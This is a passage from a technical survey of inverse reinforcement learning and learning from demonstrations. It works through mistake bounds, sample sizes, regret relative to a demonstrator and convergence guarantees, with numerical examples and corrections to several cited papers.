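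*Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) implies another bound, which grows linearly in d. Its algorithm also maintains a matrix that records which directions it has explored, but it cancels an update once its estimate has moved far enough from where it made that update. The paper bounds the sum, over all corrections, of how far the estimate falls short of the true reward in the direction of the correction. For rewards between −1 and 1, this sum is at most 6.375d, and each mistake contributes at least ε/2. Running the algorithm only on the rounds with a mistake therefore gives at most 12.75d/ε mistakes. For ε = 0.1, this bound is larger than the ellipsoid bound when d = 5 (637 against 269) but much smaller when d = 100 (12,750 against about 121,000).

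The tolerance ε cannot be zero, because the lower bound grows without limit as ε shrinks. Removing the tolerance requires restricting the tasks. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) considers integer linear programs, in which the options are lists of whole numbers, with reward weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. These tasks guarantee a margin, which the paper uses to bound the number of mistakes independently of the number of rounds.

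### When each demonstration is a single drive

So far the human has revealed exact occupancies. In the single-drive version of the algorithm, the human takes over where the agent erred, and one drive gives only a noisy estimate of the human's policy. Amin and colleagues therefore collect a batch of n mistakes, average the corrections and make one cut per batch.

The tasks in a batch may depend on each other in any way, because the proof uses the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, as the proof for DAgger did. The proof allows ε/3 for the noise in the drives and another ε/3 for stopping them after finitely many steps. The remaining ε/3 replaces ε in the argument above, so there are at most 2d(d + 1) ln(12√d/ε) cuts, or 335 in the example.

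The batch size printed in the theorem is wrong. It is

n = ln(4d(d + 1) ln(6√d/ε)/δ) / (32ε²),

and the conference version of Amin and colleagues has the same formula. But in their own proof each deviation can be as large as 4, and the average must stay within ε/3. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality then requires

n ≥ 288 ln(4d(d + 1) ln(12√d/ε)/δ) / ε².

For d = 5, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the printed formula gives a batch of 30, while the proof requires about 274,000. Belogolovsky and colleagues give a similar theorem for their extended setting, with the constant, 512, correctly in the numerator.

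The mistake does not affect the order of the bound, which is d²/ε² up to logarithms, but in the example the total comes to about 92 million mistakes. The sharper version of the inequality used earlier reduces the batch to about 63,000 and the total to about 21 million. Since the estimate doesn't change within a batch, an agent that faces the same task every day would make the same error tens of thousands of times before its first correction.

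Batches need to be large mostly because the drives are random. If the transition law and the human's policy are both deterministic, one drive determines the occupancies up to the cut-off, so a batch of one is enough.

### What the agent may never learn

We can't tell from the bound on mistakes when the last one will occur. If the toll stays the same for ten years and then changes, the agent may make its next mistake on the day of the change. Ten years without a mistake are no evidence that it won't, unless the tasks are independent draws. The ellipsoid doesn't help us predict the mistake either, because its volume depends only on how many mistakes the agent has made and not on which tasks it has seen. The human therefore has to keep checking every policy.

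Losses below the tolerance ε do not count as mistakes. If ε is 0.1, an agent that loses 0.099 in each of a million tasks makes no mistakes but loses 99,000 in total. Any loss above ε counts as one mistake, however large it is.

An agent can also behave well without knowing the reward. Suppose nature repeats one task forever, such as the road with a toll of 0.3. After a single demonstration the agent can copy the driver and never err again, but it will never find out whether the right lane is worth 0.45 or 1. Amin and colleagues point out that this is the classical IRL problem, and that its ambiguity does no harm as long as the task stays the same.

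They prove a partial converse. If no possible task could cause the agent to make another mistake, its estimate is within ε of θ\* in every entry. But when nature chooses the tasks, the agent cannot make this condition hold and usually cannot tell whether it does.

More is possible if the environment is fixed but the agent may choose the task reward. It can set R = −c, so that every policy looks equally good under its current estimate. If the estimate is far enough from the truth, some of these policies are more than ε worse than the best one, and proposing one of them produces a correction. With K available policies, the final error in any entry of the reward is at most

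ε√((K − 1)/2) / spread,

where the spread is the d-th largest singular value of the matrix of occupancies after subtracting their average. It measures how much the policies differ in the direction in which they differ least. On the toll road, the two policies have occupancies 0 and 0.9 in the right lane. The spread is 0.64 and the error bound is 0.11, which is also what dividing the tolerance of 0.1 by the difference of 0.9 gives. If the car could not change lanes, the spread would be zero and no toll would reveal anything.

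### When the agent picks the tasks

If the agent can also choose the environment, it can identify the reward after order log(1/ε) demonstrations, regardless of the number of states. In the earlier example, seven demonstrations were enough for an accuracy of 0.01 because each demonstration tested every state at once. The adversary in the lower bound allows only one test per task, which is why that bound has an extra factor of d.

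This works even without task rewards. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner change only where actions lead. The learner first finds the best and worst states by having the human choose between pairs of states, as in a knockout tournament. For every other state, it then offers the human a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds by binary search. The number of experiments is of order log(d/ε), and 20 are enough for 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01. Without task rewards to fix the units, the learner recovers a reward scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the method cannot recognise a human who is indifferent to everything.

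A real experimenter can rarely change the environment this freely. Amin and Singh also consider one who can only add walls to a maze. In one maze, a subject always takes the shortest path to square x, so its path doesn't reveal whether it also likes square y on the way. In a second maze, x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the subject goes to y. In simulations on a 10 × 10 grid with rewards from 0 to 10, the best estimate from any single maze was still off by more than 5 in some square. They suggest choosing the next maze that is guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of candidate rewards. They prove that this greedy rule needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy to rule out nearly as much.

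### If the human slips

A single wrong demonstration can invalidate the mistake bound. Suppose that on the toll road the agent has made one mistake and its range is 0 to 1. The toll is now 0.2 and the agent correctly switches, but the distracted driver objects and demonstrates staying on the left. The agent discards everything above 0.5, including the true value of 0.9. If the toll is then 0.7 every day, the agent stays on the left and loses 0.18 each time. Each correction moves its estimate closer to 0.5 but never past it, so the agent never stops making mistakes.

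The bound at least makes it possible to detect such problems. With d = 5 and ε = 0.1, a 270th mistake proves that one of the assumptions is false.

The proof does not require the human to behave optimally, however. It uses the demonstration only once, to conclude that x\* is better than x by more than ε under θ\*. The demonstrator can therefore be far from optimal, as long as every correction improves on the agent's policy by more than ε, and the bound then limits the number of rounds with such a correction. Gupta and colleagues require only that the human's choice be at least as good as the agent's in each round. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound that also holds for an expert who does not optimise, and adds variants that tolerate some corrupted feedback.

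Demonstrations can also be slightly inconsistent. Belogolovsky and colleagues let the reward vary between rounds or between demonstrators, as long as every reward stays close to a common one. With five features, γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1 per step, however, each weight must be within 0.0025 of its common value. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) allows larger lapses by the human when the learner sees the human's action in every round. Its bound on the learner's total loss relative to those actions includes a term that grows with the square root of the human's own total loss, so if the human's loss is 100 times as large, that term is only ten times as large.

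The closest result about outright wrong answers comes from contextual search, where the learner guesses a number and finds out only whether the truth is higher or lower. *Contextual Search in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (2020) reports that even a few irrational responders can defeat the classical algorithms. In *Corruption-Robust Contextual Search through Density Updates*, Paes Leme, Podimata and Schneider (2022) prove a bound of order C + d log(1/ε) on the number of errors larger than ε, where C is the total amount of corruption, so wrong answers add to the number of mistakes instead of making it unlimited. This result does not carry over directly to repeated IRL, because the combination of unknown numbers being tested there, v, depends on the policy the agent proposes. In contextual search, the learner knows that combination before it guesses.

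### If the agent's model is wrong

The agent needs the transition law of every task to compute occupancies. Suppose that, for every state and action, the absolute errors in its transition probabilities add up to at most β, and that it computes both its own and the human's occupancies from this model. Each list of occupancies is then off by at most γβ/(1 − γ) in total. If the task rewards also lie between −1 and 1, the proof still works with ε replaced by

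ε − 4γβ/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is 0.1 − 36β. For β = 0.0014 the ceiling rises from 269 to 311, and from about β = 0.0028 the argument fails. An agent that must learn the transition law from data will struggle to reach this accuracy when nature can change the law with every task. Belogolovsky and colleagues note that most work on learning from demonstrations treats estimating the transition law as a separate problem. A finite-sample guarantee for that step needs its own condition on where the data come from.

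### If errors go unnoticed

Deciding whether a policy falls short by more than ε is hard, because the human has to judge its average result over everything that might happen. Amin and colleagues reply that the human only has to answer yes or no, and that a shortfall the human doesn't notice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake.

On that definition, the ceiling of 269 still holds, but it limits only the mistakes that the human notices. If the human notices each mistake with probability 10%, whatever has happened before, the expected number of actual mistakes can be ten times as high, or 2,690. If the human never notices a certain kind of mistake, such as harm to somebody out of sight, the agent can repeat it forever. If the human's threshold is merely vague, so that they always object to losses above 0.1 and never to losses below 0.05, the ceiling rises only to 311, the bound for ε = 0.05.

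Observing what people choose avoids the need for such judgements. Gollapudi and colleagues consider a navigation service that suggests a route and then records which one the user takes. This works if the user always takes the route they like best. But a user may instead accept any suggestion that seems good enough, or look only for a route at least as good as the suggestion. If the service suggests a single route, such a user can follow it every time, and the service learns nothing.

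## Bounding the loss relative to the demonstrator

The mistake bound requires a human who compares every policy with the best one. A learner that only has to do about as well as the demonstrator doesn't need this human. It sees what the demonstrator did in each task, but never finds out whether its own choice was good. It also doesn't have to recover the reward.

The loss relative to the demonstrator can be bounded for any demonstrator. The result is a finite-sample guarantee when the situations are drawn independently, and a regret bound when they arrive in an arbitrary sequence. The finite-sample guarantee assumes that the learner will face the same distribution of situations that produced the demonstrations, so it does not extend to demonstrations with arbitrary coverage.

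### A game against the worst possible reward

Syed and Schapire treat the problem as a game. The apprentice chooses a policy, and an imaginary opponent then chooses nonnegative weights that sum to 1 for the reward's features. The apprentice's score is its own value minus the expert's under those weights. If its lowest possible score is −ε, its value is at most ε below the expert's, whatever the true weights are.

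Suppose that only speed and comfort matter, and that the expert averages 0.5 on both. The car can copy the expert, drive fast (0.9 for speed and 0.2 for comfort) or drive gently (0.2 and 0.9). Driving fast scores 0.3 below the expert if only comfort counts, as does driving gently if only speed counts. But a car that tosses a coin before each drive to choose between fast and gentle driving averages 0.55 on both features, so it beats the expert by 0.05 under any weights.

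The apprentice can always do at least as well as the expert. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the order of play does not affect the result of such a game when the players may randomise. If the opponent went first, the apprentice would know the reward and could choose the best policy for it, which is at least as good as the expert's. The value of the game, v\*, is therefore never negative, and in the example it is 0.05.

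To find a good mixture, the algorithm simulates many rounds of the game. It starts with equal weights on all features and computes the best policy for those weights. It then lowers every weight, with the largest reductions for the features on which this policy most outperforms the expert. In the example, if the first policy is to drive fast, comfort gains relative weight and the next policy is to drive gently. The final apprentice picks one of the computed policies at random before each drive. At least one of them meets the guarantee on its own, but which one depends on the true weights.

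With probability at least 1 − δ, the apprentice's value is at least the expert's plus v\* − ε. If the other approximation errors are negligible, this takes

(18/ε²) × ln(2k/δ)

independent drives on the per-step scale, where k is the number of features. For ten features and ε = δ = 0.05, that is 43,139 drives. This is 36 times the earlier figure of 1,199, because the features now range from −1 to 1 (a factor of 4) and the proof divides the tolerance by three (a factor of 9). The algorithm also needs 37,302 simulated rounds, which take computing time but no further drives.

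The guarantee limits how much worse the apprentice can do than the expert, but not how much better. Abbeel and Ng's method matches the expert's feature averages, so its apprentice does nearly the same as the expert, even when the expert is poor. Syed and Schapire's apprentice can do much better than a poor expert, but only if the analyst knows whether each feature is good or bad. An analyst who doesn't know can include each feature together with its negative. The opponent can then turn any departure from the expert's averages into a loss, so v\* is 0 and the guarantee no longer includes an improvement over the expert.

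### Why the likeliest policy can be wrong

In the question-answering problem of Joshi and colleagues, each task is a single step. When the questions are drawn independently, an answer does not affect later questions, so there is no mismatch between the expert's states and the learner's. The class of rewards, 𝓡, is known and finite.

Syed and Schapire's game covers this case if we treat each candidate reward as a separate feature. Joshi and colleagues believe its guarantee then applies here too, with a sample size of order log|𝓡|/ε². They look for a faster method and explain why the most common method can fail.

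That common method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the policy that gives the demonstrated answers the highest probability. Developers of language models routinely use it to train on example answers. Foster and colleagues' guarantee for it requires the demonstrator's policy to belong to a small class of policies, and a small class of rewards is not enough.

Suppose there is one question and two candidate rewards. Reward A accepts 100 answers and reward B accepts 101, but only one answer, y, is acceptable under both. The demonstrator always gives y. A learner might turn each reward into a policy that picks uniformly at random among the answers that reward accepts, then choose the policy that makes the demonstrations more likely. Each demonstration has probability 1/100 under A's policy and 1/101 under B's, so the learner chooses A's policy, however many demonstrations there are. If B is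 the true reward, the learner is right only when it gives y, which is 1% of the time, even though always giving y would be right under either reward.

The analyst could instead allow every policy whose answers are all acceptable under some candidate reward. This class includes the demonstrator's policy but is too large. Suppose reward C accepts only "no" and reward D accepts both "yes" and "no". If C is true, a demonstrator who is always right always says "no", which also fits D. The likelihood depends only on the questions in the data, so a maximum-likelihood policy may say "yes" to all the others. With 1,000 demonstrations and 100,000 equally likely questions, such a policy is right at most 1% of the time. A sensible tie-breaking rule would avoid this failure, but maximum likelihood doesn't include one.

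Maximum likelihood trains a learner to reproduce the demonstrator's habits, which can be much harder than answering well. For example, if every answer to every question is right, a learner needs no data to answer perfectly. But a fixed number of demonstrations can't reveal the demonstrator's preferred answer to every question if there are enough possible questions.

### Learning without seeing mistakes

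To find a better method, Joshi and colleagues start with an arbitrary sequence of questions. The learner answers each question and then sees the demonstrator's answer, but doesn't find out whether its own answer was also right. For now, we assume that every answer is either right or wrong and that the demonstrator is always right.

In a majority vote, the learner discards every reward under which a demonstrated answer is wrong, then gives the answer that is right under most of the remaining rewards. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rewards when every question has one right answer, as in ordinary classification, but may eliminate very few when questions have several.

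Consider 1,001 candidate rewards and 500 yes-or-no questions, each asked once. The true reward accepts only "yes". The other 1,000 are split into 500 pairs, one for each question. Each pair accepts only "no" on its own question and accepts both answers on all the others. On the first question "no" gets 1,000 votes and "yes" gets 999, so the learner wrongly answers "no". The demonstration then eliminates only that question's pair. "No" wins by one vote again on every later question, so the learner makes 500 mistakes.

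The method of Joshi and colleagues gives every reward a weight, initially 1, and chooses the answer with the largest total weight of rewards that accept it. After the demonstration it changes the weights as follows:

- If a reward rejects the demonstrated answer, its weight becomes 0.
- If a reward accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the learner's, its weight doubles.
- If a reward accepts both answers, its weight stays the same.

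In the example, "no" is wrong only under the true reward, so that reward's weight doubles after the learner's first mistake. The vote on the second question is then tied at 998. If the learner answers "no" again, the weight doubles to 4, and "yes" wins every vote after that. The learner makes at most two mistakes instead of 500.

The general proof is short. The learner chose the answer with the most weight behind it. The rewards that accept only the demonstrated answer therefore weigh no more in total than those that accept only the learner's answer. The former double and the latter drop to 0, so the total weight never rises above its initial value of |𝓡|. The true reward never drops to 0, because the demonstrator is always right, and it doubles whenever the learner is wrong. After M mistakes its weight is 2ᴹ, so

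2ᴹ ≤ |𝓡|, or M ≤ log₂|𝓡|.

With a million candidate rewards, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes on any sequence of questions, even though it never finds out when it has made one.

### When the demonstrator also errs

If the demonstrator can be wrong, setting weights to 0 might eliminate the true reward. Joshi and colleagues therefore use a softer update, which also works for rewards anywhere between 0 and 1. Call the difference between the best possible reward on a question and the reward of the given answer the answer's shortfall. With a step size α, the update multiplies each candidate reward's weight by

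(1 + α)^(learner's shortfall) × (1 − α)^(demonstrator's shortfall),

measuring both shortfalls under that candidate.

Let G be the demonstrator's total shortfall over the whole sequence. For every reward in 𝓡 and any sequence of questions and demonstrations, the learner's total shortfall is at most

(1 + 2α)G + log₂|𝓡|/α.

Subtracting G gives the learner's regret relative to the demonstrator, which is at most 2αG + log₂|𝓡|/α. (The printed theorem allows any α below 1, but a step in its proof fails for α near 1. Values up to 1/2 are safe.)

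Suppose that 𝓡 contains a million rewards and the demonstrator loses 0.1 on average over 10,000 questions, so G = 1,000. With α = 0.1, the learner's total reward is at most about 400 below the demonstrator's, or 0.04 per question. An analyst who doesn't know G can choose α for the worst case, G = 10,000. This gives α ≈ 0.032 and a bound of about 690 for the same demonstrator.

The bound holds for all rewards in 𝓡 at once, so the learner doesn't need to know which one is true. The weights are not an estimate of the reward. With rewards C and D above, if the demonstrator always says "no", the learner can't tell whether "yes" is also right, but it still does well by answering "no", which both rewards accept.

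### From any sequence to a sample

A regret bound applies only to the sequence of questions that occurred. If all 10,000 questions were about arithmetic, the bound implies nothing about how the learner will do on history questions.

Online-to-batch conversion turns a bound that holds for any sequence into a sample bound by assuming independent draws. For example, the agent in the previous section makes at most 269 mistakes when there are five unknowns and the tolerance is 0.1. It changes its hypothesis, meaning its current estimate of the reward, only after a mistake, so it uses at most 270 hypotheses.

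Now suppose the tasks are independent draws, and a hypothesis leads to mistakes on at least 5% of them. The chance that it gets through n tasks without a mistake is at most 0.95ⁿ, which is less than exp(−0.05n). For a single hypothesis fixed in advance, 60 tasks would push this chance below 5%. But up to 270 hypotheses may each get through by luck, so by the union bound we need

270 × exp(−0.05n) ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ 171.9.

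The agent can therefore stop as soon as a hypothesis survives 172 tasks in a row. With 95% confidence, that hypothesis has an error rate below 5%. Each hypothesis that fails uses at most 172 tasks, so the agent needs at most 270 × 172 = 46,440 tasks.

The calculation multiplies the chances of surviving each task, which requires the tasks to be independent, and the 5% applies only to future tasks from the same distribution. Without these assumptions, surviving 172 tasks is no better evidence than the ten years at an unchanged toll.

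Littlestone (1989), in *From On-Line to Batch Learning*, analysed a different conversion, which collects all the hypotheses and then chooses the one that does best in a separate testing phase. The agent can instead record the hypothesis it held in each task and, for every new task, use the one it held in a randomly chosen old task. Its error rate is then the average over the sequence, which is at most 269/n plus an allowance for chance. Freedman's inequality, which is tighter than the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality when errors are rare, shows that 6,644 tasks bring this average below 5% with 95% confidence.

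This is far fewer than 46,440, but the survival test may stop much earlier than its worst case and leaves the agent with a single hypothesis. Both the survival test and a testing phase require somebody to point out mistakes. Averaging works without that feedback, so it also works for Joshi and colleagues' learner, which never sees its own mistakes.

### What an arbitrary demonstrator costs

Joshi and colleagues run their method once through n independent demonstrations and store the policy used at each step. For every new question, the learner picks one of these policies at random. If the demonstrator is optimal, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's value is within ε of the demonstrator's after

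(16 log₂|𝓡| + 12 log₂(2/δ)) / ε

demonstrations. For a million rewards and ε = δ = 0.05, this is 7,656. The number covers all rewards in 𝓡 simultaneously. For the one true reward, fixed before anyone collects the data, the proof needs only 4 log₂|𝓡| in place of 16 log₂|𝓡|, which reduces the number to 2,872.

For an arbitrary demonstrator, the sample size is of order log|𝓡|/ε². With the same values and the constants in the theorem, it is about 1.85 million. Neither bound depends on the number of questions or answers. The fast bound also allows the demonstrator to vary its choice among correct answers based on what came before, whereas the general bound assumes it follows a fixed policy.

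Letting the demonstrator be arbitrary is therefore not enough to rule out a finite-sample guarantee on the value lost relative to the demonstrator, although it is enough to rule one out for the feasible reward set.

Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, prove that a learner that gives one answer cannot in general improve on a sample complexity of 1/ε². Their example has one question and two answers, only one of which is right. The demonstrator gives the right answer with probability 1/2 + 2ε. A learner that tosses a coin is right half the time, so it falls 2ε short of the demonstrator. To come within ε, a learner has to find out which answer the demonstrator favours.

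For ε = 0.05, the demonstrator is right 60% of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, 150 demonstrations are enough to identify the favoured answer by majority with 95% confidence. For ε = 0.005, the demonstrator is right 51% of the time, and the same calculation gives 14,979. Making the tolerance 10 times smaller multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by about 100, and no method can avoid growth of this order.

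Learning is slow here because the demonstrator errs almost as often as it is right. The size of 𝓡 is not the cause, since it contains only two rewards. For single answers, Chakraborty and Ma prove a lower bound that contains a term of order Δ/ε² when the demonstrator's average shortfall is at most Δ. This term vanishes for an optimal demonstrator, which is consistent with the faster bound above.

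### Giving two answers

A learner who may give two answers to the question above can give both a and b. One of them is right, so the learner beats the demonstrator without seeing any demonstrations. Chakraborty and Ma show that a similar advantage holds in general. They score a learner by the best of its k answers and compare this with the demonstrator's single answer. For any k of at least 2 and any demonstrator, a sufficient number of independent demonstrations is

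(3 ln|𝓡|/ln k + 3 ln(1/δ) + 1) / ε.

For a million rewards and ε = δ = 0.05, this is 1,396 with two answers and 560 with ten, compared with about 1.85 million for a single answer. Part of that gap comes from loose constants, but part comes from the change from 1/ε² to 1/ε.

When each answer is either right or wrong, the method first chooses the answer that is right under the largest total weight of rewards. It chooses each further answer the same way, but counts only the rewards under which all the previous answers are wrong. After the demonstration, it multiplies a reward's weight by 1 + k/4 if the demonstrated answer is right under that reward and all the learner's answers are wrong, and by 3/4 if at least one of the learner's answers is right and the demonstrated one is wrong.

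The total weight still cannot rise. Suppose the rewards that accept only the demonstrated answer have total weight w. The learner could have chosen that answer at any of its k picks, so each pick must have added at least as much weight from rewards that reject the demonstrated answer as it gave up from rewards that accept it, which is at least w. Over k picks, the rewards that accept only the learner's answers therefore weigh at least kw. These rewards lose a quarter of their weight, which is at least the kw/4 gained by the rewards that accept only the demonstrated answer.

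On any sequence of questions, the demonstrator's total reward therefore exceeds that of the learner's best answers by at most ln|𝓡|/ln(1 + k/4). With a million rewards and two answers per question, the limit is 34, regardless of how long the sequence is or how often the demonstrator errs. With a single answer per question, the comparable bound grew with the demonstrator's errors.

If one policy must match the demonstrator under every reward in 𝓡 at once, the 1/ε rate still holds, but the benefit of giving more than two answers, a factor of 1/ln k, can disappear when ε is small. The comparison also assumes somebody can recognise the best answer. A programmer can test two candidate programs and keep the one that works, but a car approaching a fallen tree cannot try both braking and swerving. Chakraborty and Ma leave open how much an imperfect judge would add to the loss.

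### A low bar

If the demonstrator performs poorly, a learner that matches it does too. In the two-answer example with ε = 0.05, the demonstrator is right 60% of the time, so a learner that is right only 55% of the time meets the guarantee. More demonstrations bring the guaranteed accuracy closer to 60%, but not above it.

The learner may not be able to tell that the demonstrator is poor. If the demonstrator splits 60 to 40 between two answers, one answer may be wrong, or both may be right and the demonstrator may merely prefer one. The bound on value lost relative to the demonstrator holds in both cases, but it shows that the learner is close to optimal only in the second. An analyst who needs a stated level of performance must therefore get separate evidence of how good the demonstrator is.

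The guarantees also require the class 𝓡 to contain the true reward. If none of the candidate rewards takes pedestrians into account, the learner may treat a considerate driver's stops at crossings as errors. A larger class makes such omissions less likely and requires few extra demonstrations. With 1,000 parameters stored as 32-bit numbers, log₂|𝓡| is at most 32,000, and the bound for an optimal demonstrator is about 10.2 million. The obstacle for large classes is computation rather than data, because a direct implementation would have to store up to 2³²⁰⁰⁰ weights. Joshi and colleagues leave a practical version as an open problem.

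### More than one step

The single-step results extend to longer tasks if transitions are deterministic, because the learner can then treat a whole sequence of actions as one answer. This applies to a language model that writes a reply piece by piece, since each new state is the text so far plus the latest addition. Joshi and colleagues note that the transitions may even be unknown, as long as they belong to a known finite class.

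In traffic, the same actions can lead to different states, so the learner needs a policy that responds to what happens rather than a fixed sequence of actions. It also has to know which states that policy will reach. Syed and Schapire's algorithm computes this from a known transition law. *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning* (2019) extends the algorithm from discounted reward to long-run average reward, but also assumes that the transition law is known.

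When the transition law is unknown, the learner can practise in the environment. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) uses a fixed set of expert recordings, unlike DAgger, which asks the expert to label the states the learner reaches. One part of the algorithm chooses policies, and another chooses costs that make those policies look bad compared with the expert. The learner's regret is at most the sum of these two parts' regrets plus a statistical error due to the finite number of recordings. Practice can reduce the average regret of both parts, but only more expert recordings can reduce the statistical error.

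## Settling for a guarantee that holds only in the long run

Even when we cannot compute in advance how many demonstrations are enough, it may be possible to prove that the error goes to zero as observation continues. Such proofs can hold when observations depend on each other and when we do not know how rare some situations are. But each result below specifies how the demonstrator chooses or learns, so none covers an arbitrary demonstrator. Most also assume an environment with fixed laws.

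### Counting choices forever

Cao and colleagues watch one demonstrator for a long time instead of collecting separate drives. The observed frequency of each action in each state converges to the demonstrator's policy if every state keeps recurring. Counting where each action leads from each state recovers the transition law in the same way.

Two conditions together ensure that every state recurs. The demonstrator's objective must include entropy regularisation, which gives every action a positive probability, and some sequence of actions must lead from each state to every other with positive probability. Neither condition sets a minimum for these probabilities, so no number of steps fixed in advance is enough to make a visit to every state likely.

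An observer who knows the full list of states and actions could instead stop when each action has occurred 400 times in each state. That many occurrences determine an action's probability to within about 10%, with 95% confidence, however rare the action is. This precision suits the reward too, because Cao and colleagues show that every reward that fits the policy has the form

λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state),

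where π(a|s) is the action's probability, λ is the weight of the regularisation and v can be any function of the state. An error of 10% in the probability shifts the first term by about 0.1λ. The terms in v are the potential shaping described earlier, so v remains unknown however long the observer watches.

Under the two conditions, this rule eventually stops, but nobody can say when. If the road to some village has closed for good, the observer waits forever and can never tell from the record whether the road is closed or just rarely used.

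### Watching someone who is still learning

In the earlier film example from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the viewer finds out how enjoyable each film was. The observer, a recommendation system, sees only the viewer's choices and updates its estimate of the reward after each one.

The learner can be one of two kinds. A no-regret learner's total reward over T choices falls short of that of the best fixed choice by at most f(T), where f(T)/T tends to 0. A Boltzmann learner chooses according to the Boltzmann model described earlier, with reliability β and its current estimate of the reward. The errors in its estimates add up to at most f(T), which again grows more slowly than T.

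The observer's error can mean three things, each summed over the T steps. The most lenient measure is the value lost by taking the action that looks best under the observer's estimate. A stricter one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the Boltzmann policies for the estimated and the true reward. The strictest is the largest error in the estimated reward of any action. If a sum grows more slowly than T, the average error tends to 0. For a single state, the results are:

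| Error measure | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| Value lost | At most 1 + f(T) | Conjectured to be of order √T |
| Divergence between policies | Can grow in proportion to T | Conjectured to be of order √T |
| Largest error in the reward | Can grow in proportion to T | Of order √T, if f(T) is and no action is too rare |

The negative results have a short proof, which relies on the fact that a no-regret learner doesn't have to try the alternatives. Suppose there are two genres and the viewer watches a thriller every evening. The viewer's reward may be 1 for thrillers and 0 for comedies, or 0.5 for both. Either way, the choices are the same and regret is zero. No estimate can be closer than 0.25 to both pairs of rewards, so for at least one pair the errors over 1,000 evenings add up to 250 or more. The rewards for the two genres sum to 1 in both cases, so this is not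 the usual ambiguity about an added constant.

The observer can still act well by recommending whatever the viewer chose the evening before. Its loss each evening is then the viewer's loss on the previous evening, except on the first, when it has to guess and can lose at most 1. Its total loss is therefore at most 1 + f(T).

The observer can turn these daily recommendations into a final one by picking an evening at random and repeating its recommendation. The expected loss is then at most (1 + f(T))/T. Unlike online-to-batch conversion, this step doesn't need independent draws, because the reward stays the same throughout. If f(T) is at most √T, 440 evenings are enough to bring the expected loss below 0.05. An observer who knows only that f(T)/T tends to 0 can't compute how many evenings are enough.

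### Copying a learner in more than one state

For tasks with |S| states, Abdel Sadek and colleagues claim that the value lost is at most |S| + f(T). In each state, their observer repeats the action the learner last took there, and they say the same proof applies. But they measure the loss by letting the observer's own choices determine which states come next, and the claim is false under that measure.

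Suppose a road forks into two others, neither of which leads back. One gives a reward of 1 per step, the other gives nothing, and the driver takes the rewarding one immediately. The driver's regret is 0, so with three states the claimed bound is 3. But the observer must first choose a road before it has seen anything. For at least one of the two possible rewards, any method chooses wrongly with probability at least 1/2 and then gets no reward on any later step. Over 100 steps, the expected loss is at least 49.5.

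The trouble can also arise when errors are reversible. Even if the worthless road had an exit, a driver who never took that road would never demonstrate the exit. An observer who copies the driver would have nothing to copy there and might never leave.

The argument does work if we judge the observer's choices in the states that the learner reaches, so it covers an observer that advises the learner but not one that acts in its place. Let u be the most value that one wrong action can lose, and suppose that the value lost by an action does not depend on how much of the task remains. The observer can lose u on the first visit to each state. On each later visit, it loses what the learner lost on the previous visit to that state, so its expected total loss is at most u|S| + f(T).

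### Learners who keep choosing at random

An observer can learn more from a Boltzmann learner because it never stops choosing the less attractive options. The observer takes the logarithm of each action's share of the choices so far and divides by β, which it has to know. This recovers the rewards up to an additive constant, which a convention such as requiring the rewards to have a fixed sum removes. The learner's early mistakes remain in the counts, but their influence fades in proportion to f(t)/t. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality bounds the error caused by the randomness of the choices, as it did for DAgger.

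With probability at least 1 − δ, once every action has occurred, the error after t choices is at most

(2/(κβ)) × √(2 ln(2kT/δ)/t) + f(t)/(κt),

where k is the number of actions, T is the total number of choices, and κ is the smallest probability of any action, either in the counts or under the true reward. Suppose a viewer with β = 2 enjoys thrillers 0.5 more than comedies, and so ends up choosing comedies 27% of the time. With κ = 0.25, δ = 0.05 and f(t) = √t, the bound after 10,000 evenings is about 0.25, half the difference it is supposed to measure.

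The √T rate in the table leaves out κ, which can be as small as 0.12 for β = 2 and 0.000045 for β = 10 if two rewards may differ by as much as 1. A more reliable chooser therefore makes the reward harder to recover, just as a rarely used action made the feasible set harder to recover. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a similar bound for problems with many states. The bound weights each state's error by the square root of its share of visits, so states that the learner rarely enters contribute little.

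The conjectures in the table state that the divergence is of order β√(kT), with no dependence on κ. A weaker version already follows from the bound above. If every estimated reward is off by at most e, the best-looking action loses at most 2e, and the divergence is at most 2βe. So if the total reward error is of order √T, the total loss and the total divergence are too. It is still unknown whether the dependence on κ is necessary. The conjectures also lack a term for the learner's speed. A very slow learner could choose identically under two different rewards for much longer than √T steps, so the conjectures can't hold without some limit on f.

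Abdel Sadek and colleagues also state that a bound on the divergence implies a bound of the same order on the value lost. This is true only if the constant can depend on the reward. With β = 1 and two actions whose values differ by 0.1, an estimate that narrowly prefers the wrong action has a divergence of about 0.00125 but loses 0.1, 80 times as much. If the values differ by 0.01, the ratio is 800. Their printed proof gives a bound of order √(T × divergence), so a divergence of order √T would allow a loss of order T^(3/4). The average loss would still go to zero, but more slowly.

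### Learners who follow a gradient

An observer can recover the reward from a few learning steps if it knows how the learner improves. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) gives the example of a driver practising on a new circuit. The early laps include dangerous situations that an expert would avoid, so the observer can see which states the driver wants to get out of.

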